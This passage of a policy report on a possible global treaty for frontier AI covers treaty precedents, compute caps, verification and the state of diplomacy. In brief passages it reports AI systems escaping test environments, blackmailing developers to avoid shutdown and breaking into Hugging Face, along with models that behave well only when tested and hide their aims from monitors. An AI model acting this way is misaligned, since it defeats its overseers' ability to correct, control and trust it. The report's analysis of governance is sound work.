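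South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and later let inspectors verify the dismantling. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production of gases that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. It has 198 parties, including every UN member state. Members may not trade these gases with countries outside the protocol, so a country that refused to join would have lost its suppliers and customers. A fund helps developing countries pay for substitutes. If members cannot agree unanimously to tighten the limit on a gas the protocol already covers, a two-thirds vote can impose the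 tighter limit on all of them.

The protocol has ended about 99 percent of the production of these gases, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040. But from about 2013, factories in eastern China illegally made large amounts of CFC-11, a gas banned worldwide since 2010. Scientists found the breach by measuring the air and reported it in 2018, and emissions then fell sharply.

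### Five functions, applied to AI

The record of these treaties suggests five functions that a global AI agreement would need:

- Wide membership, so that companies cannot escape a ban by moving. The Montreal Protocol achieved this partly by making it expensive to stay out.
- A common definition of what the agreement forbids, so that the same model is not lawful in one member state and illegal in the next.
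- Verification by outsiders. The Soviet programme shows how little a broad ban can achieve without it.
- A response to a breach, preferably settled in advance. Members of the chemical weapons treaty took until 2021 to suspend Syria's vote.
- A way to update the rules. In 2019 the same treaty's members added the Novichok nerve agents to its inspection lists, some 20 months after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury.

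The table tests the main types of AI rule against these functions.

| Rule | Membership or reach | Common definition | Verification | Response to a breach | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act bans | 27 states and foreign firms that sell there | Ten defined practices | Complaints and inspections | Fines and withdrawal from the market | New EU legislation |
| China's chatbot rules | Services for the public in mainland China | 31 named risks | Company tests, which officials can repeat | Suspension of the service | New rules from ministries |
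| California SB 53 | One state, home to many leading developers | Catastrophic risk, by deaths or damage | Developers' own assessments | Up to $1 million per violation | New state legislation |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nearly every state | Names two uses without defining them | Governments report on themselves | None | A new recommendation |
| Council of Europe convention | One ratification; not in force | None; each party decides | Governments would report to the other parties | Recommendations | Parties can negotiate additions |
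| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Each company sets its own threshold | Mostly company tests | Bad publicity | Companies revise their own thresholds |

Most of the five functions already exist somewhere, but no single rule supplies them all. The text with the widest membership, UNESCO's, is also one of the weakest, because governments readily accept texts that require little of them. The EU's bans come closest to supplying all five, but they apply only to the EU market and do not cover dangerous model capabilities.

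### A model that helps make a biological weapon

Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide biology students through laboratory work on a dangerous virus that they could not do with only textbooks and a search engine. The company plans to publish the model's weights next month.

What happens next depends on where the company is. As with a model that helps make nerve agents, the European Commission could restrict this model, while California would only require a large developer to disclose the risk. Elsewhere, the company might not have had to test the model. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the jurisdictions they surveyed, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

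The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on their territory, and in 2004 the UN Security Council ordered all states to pass laws against making them. But the convention does not mention software, and it would be hard to argue that a company violates it by releasing a general-purpose model with many peaceful uses. The convention also has no inspectors to investigate suspected violations.

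Under an agreement with all five functions, the same case might proceed as follows:

1. The parties have already set a limit. For example, a model may not raise the share of untrained people who complete a set of harmless practice tasks by more than ten percentage points.
2. The company notifies its national authority before release, and independent testers run a trial. Of 100 people with only a search engine, 8 complete the tasks. Of 100 people who also have the model, 31 do.
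3. The difference is 23 points, so the authority must prohibit the release. The company can retrain the model and apply again, but because it wants to publish the weights, the testers must also try to strip out any safeguards.
4. International inspectors check the records of the trial and repeat part of it.
5. If the government lets the company release the model anyway, the other parties can stop exporting AI chips to that country.

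Such trials already exist and are known as uplift studies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which records a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, suggests using them to test whether a model has crossed a red line on manipulation.

The main benefit of a binding global agreement is that a company could not avoid its limits by moving to another member state. A government could also hold back a dangerous model without fearing that a foreign rival would release an equivalent one. The agreement would do much less about a model that someone had already published. It could also fail if a government hid a model from inspectors, as the chemical weapons treaty failed in Syria.

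### Testing models or counting chips

Proposals for a global agreement differ on what inspectors would check. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes an international body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would audit whether AI systems stay within agreed limits on uses and behaviours.

Participants in the London meeting suggested ways to support such audits, though The Future Society notes that they did not all agree. Companies that rent out computing power would keep logs of large AI workloads so regulators could see where someone was training a powerful model. Developers would make tamper-proof statements about their models before release. For example, a developer could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of its test results, which is a short code calculated from the file. If the developer later changed a single figure, the code would no longer match.

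A second approach limits the computing power used to train a model. The most detailed draft is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would set three levels for new training runs:

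- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs approval, and officials monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.

The upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Several existing models took more than that to train, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much. People could keep using existing AI, but developers could not train new models above the limit.

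Member states would find existing AI chips through company reports, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by NVIDIA, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

By a rough calculation, this limit would still let someone with a small hidden cluster train an unapproved model, but not a very large one. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and real training runs might reach half that speed, so sixteen chips would perform about 8 × 10^15. They would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the illegal level of 10^24.

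The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation. This is probably its most intrusive part, since officials can count chips in a building but would have to interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers to find forbidden research. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, but they consider this better than a race to build superintelligence.

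Any limit on training also raises the question of when to lift it. Finke examined nuclear, biological and environmental agreements and found that none included a condition that would end the whole treaty. Most only have rules for how a single member may leave. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out what has to be true before AI development can safely continue.

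A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and respond.

The two approaches suit different dangers. A limit on computation is easier to check, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it helps with biological weapons.

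### Where the diplomacy stands

No government has put a global treaty with AI red lines to formal negotiation. The broadest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A month earlier, the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm". The Dialogue is open to every country, but the UN describes it as a platform for discussion, and it cannot impose rules. The next session is scheduled for New York in 2027.

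On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called on the countries that develop AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on what AI must never be permitted to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). This group is much smaller than the whole UN, which could make agreement easier, and it would include the countries that make AI chips. Türk said that an AI system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. By that standard, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were probably too powerful.

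UN Secretary-General Guterres wants a framework for AI risks within a year. In Barbados on 23 November, he suggested that states start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to verify its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

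In the same speech, he repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. For AI in general, he asked only for a "multilateral framework", which could be voluntary.

Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, according to Xinhua. Such pools could give countries without an AI industry a reason to join an AI treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund encouraged countries to join the agreement to protect the ozone layer.

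Britain has the most concrete plan for 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
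- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims rather than prohibitions, and the announcement does not specify whether the compact would be binding. The third guardrail would provide some verification, and the second would help governments notice breaches. But without a shared threshold, an expert who found that a model helped with biological weapons could not say whether the compact allowed the model's release. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so a delay in reaching that agreement could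 also delay the British law.

The United States holds the G20 presidency until then, and Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that it would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. A statement by G20 ministers in September called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while leaving room for international discussion. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, describes an administration divided over AI, so American policy may still change.

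### Whether a treaty is realistic

American opposition is the most serious practical obstacle to a binding global agreement. Schwab and colleagues report Anton Leicht's view that no international instrument can bind the US government. The Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. A treaty without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members would be hard to use against the United States, because other countries depend on American chips and models.

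Supporters reply that the United States could have its own reasons to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government that became worried about American models would therefore want an agreement that also stopped China. The United States helped lead the negotiations on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons because it expected to benefit from limits on other countries.

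Neither argument implies that a treaty is close. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. According to a Chatham House study discussed by Schwab and colleagues, meaningful coordination is likely only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. Governments would have little time to draft a treaty in a crisis, which is a good reason to prepare a text and train inspectors now.

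### Whether anyone could verify it

Copying a model's weights leaves no trace comparable to the shaking from a nuclear test or a banned gas that stays in the air for years. A model may also behave well in testing because it recognises the test, and The Future Society reports the concern that current monitoring tools may not detect a model that hides its aims in this way. If honest countries obeyed an agreement while others secretly broke it, the result could be worse than having no agreement.

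A treaty might be verifiable because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. Verification can also improve after a treaty begins. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and in 1997 the agency approved a stronger protocol that gives them wider access.

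Both replies are stronger for very large models than for small, dangerous ones. Distilling a large model into one with 8 billion parameters would take about 10^23 FLOP, or about five months on 16 unmonitored H100s. The small model could keep the larger one's knowledge of viruses and never be detected under a rule based on chips. The best protection would be to keep the larger model from giving dangerous answers to begin with.

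### Whether a treaty would freeze bad definitions

Diplomats setting a limit on AI in 2023 would have known little about models that reason at length or work in teams. The EU needed many months to add nudification to its list of bans, even with a single legislature. Almost 200 governments would usually take longer to agree on such a change, and any of them could use the negotiations to demand something unrelated. A definition that is too weak also does harm, because a company can cite compliance as proof that its model is safe.

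The older treaties partly solved this problem by separating the basic ban from the technical details. The chemical weapons treaty permanently bans chemicals based on their intended purpose, and has separate lists of chemicals that its members can change. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit models that give substantial help with biological weapons and leave the test tasks and pass marks to a technical committee. But governments would have to agree to be bound by the decisions of the committee or a majority of members. They accepted this for refrigerator gases, but may refuse it for a technology on which their armies and economies depend.

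### Whether national law should come first

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own law before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. For instance, a parliament that already funds an AI safety institute could give it the power to delay a release. Governments would also learn from national laws which definitions work before a treaty made those definitions hard to change.

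This is a convincing argument about what to do first, but it does not make a treaty unnecessary. A parliament can require tests from companies that want to sell in its market, but it cannot stop a company in another country from publishing model weights that anyone can download. Treaties also depend on national law. A treaty on biological weapons, for example, needs national police and courts to enforce it.

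A related criticism is that treaties bind states, while private companies build most frontier AI. SCL's *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that international law is ill-suited to dealing with these companies' economic power. The chemical weapons treaty suggests that this problem is manageable, because it required its members to pass laws binding their own companies, which is why inspectors can enter privately owned plants.

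### Whether international law already imposes duties

Some lawyers answer these objections by arguing that governments are already bound. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, points out that the International Court of Justice has applied the rules on the use of force to all weapons, whatever the technology. Most international rules are general enough to cover AI in the same way.

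One such rule dates from a 1949 case about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held Albania responsible because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Suppose a government's own safety institute reports that a local company's model can help people make a dangerous virus, and the government does nothing. If someone then uses the model to start an outbreak abroad, the victims' government could argue that the first government failed in its duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

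On this view, a treaty would mainly make an existing duty more precise, which weakens the objection that it would take away a freedom states now have. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings call for urgent international legal work.

The general duty would be hard to use in the virus case. No rule specifies how much help from a model is too much, or how much testing a careful government must require. The government could reply that it had never ordered a test and so did not know of the danger. The court could hear the case only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction, and the case would come after people had fallen ill.
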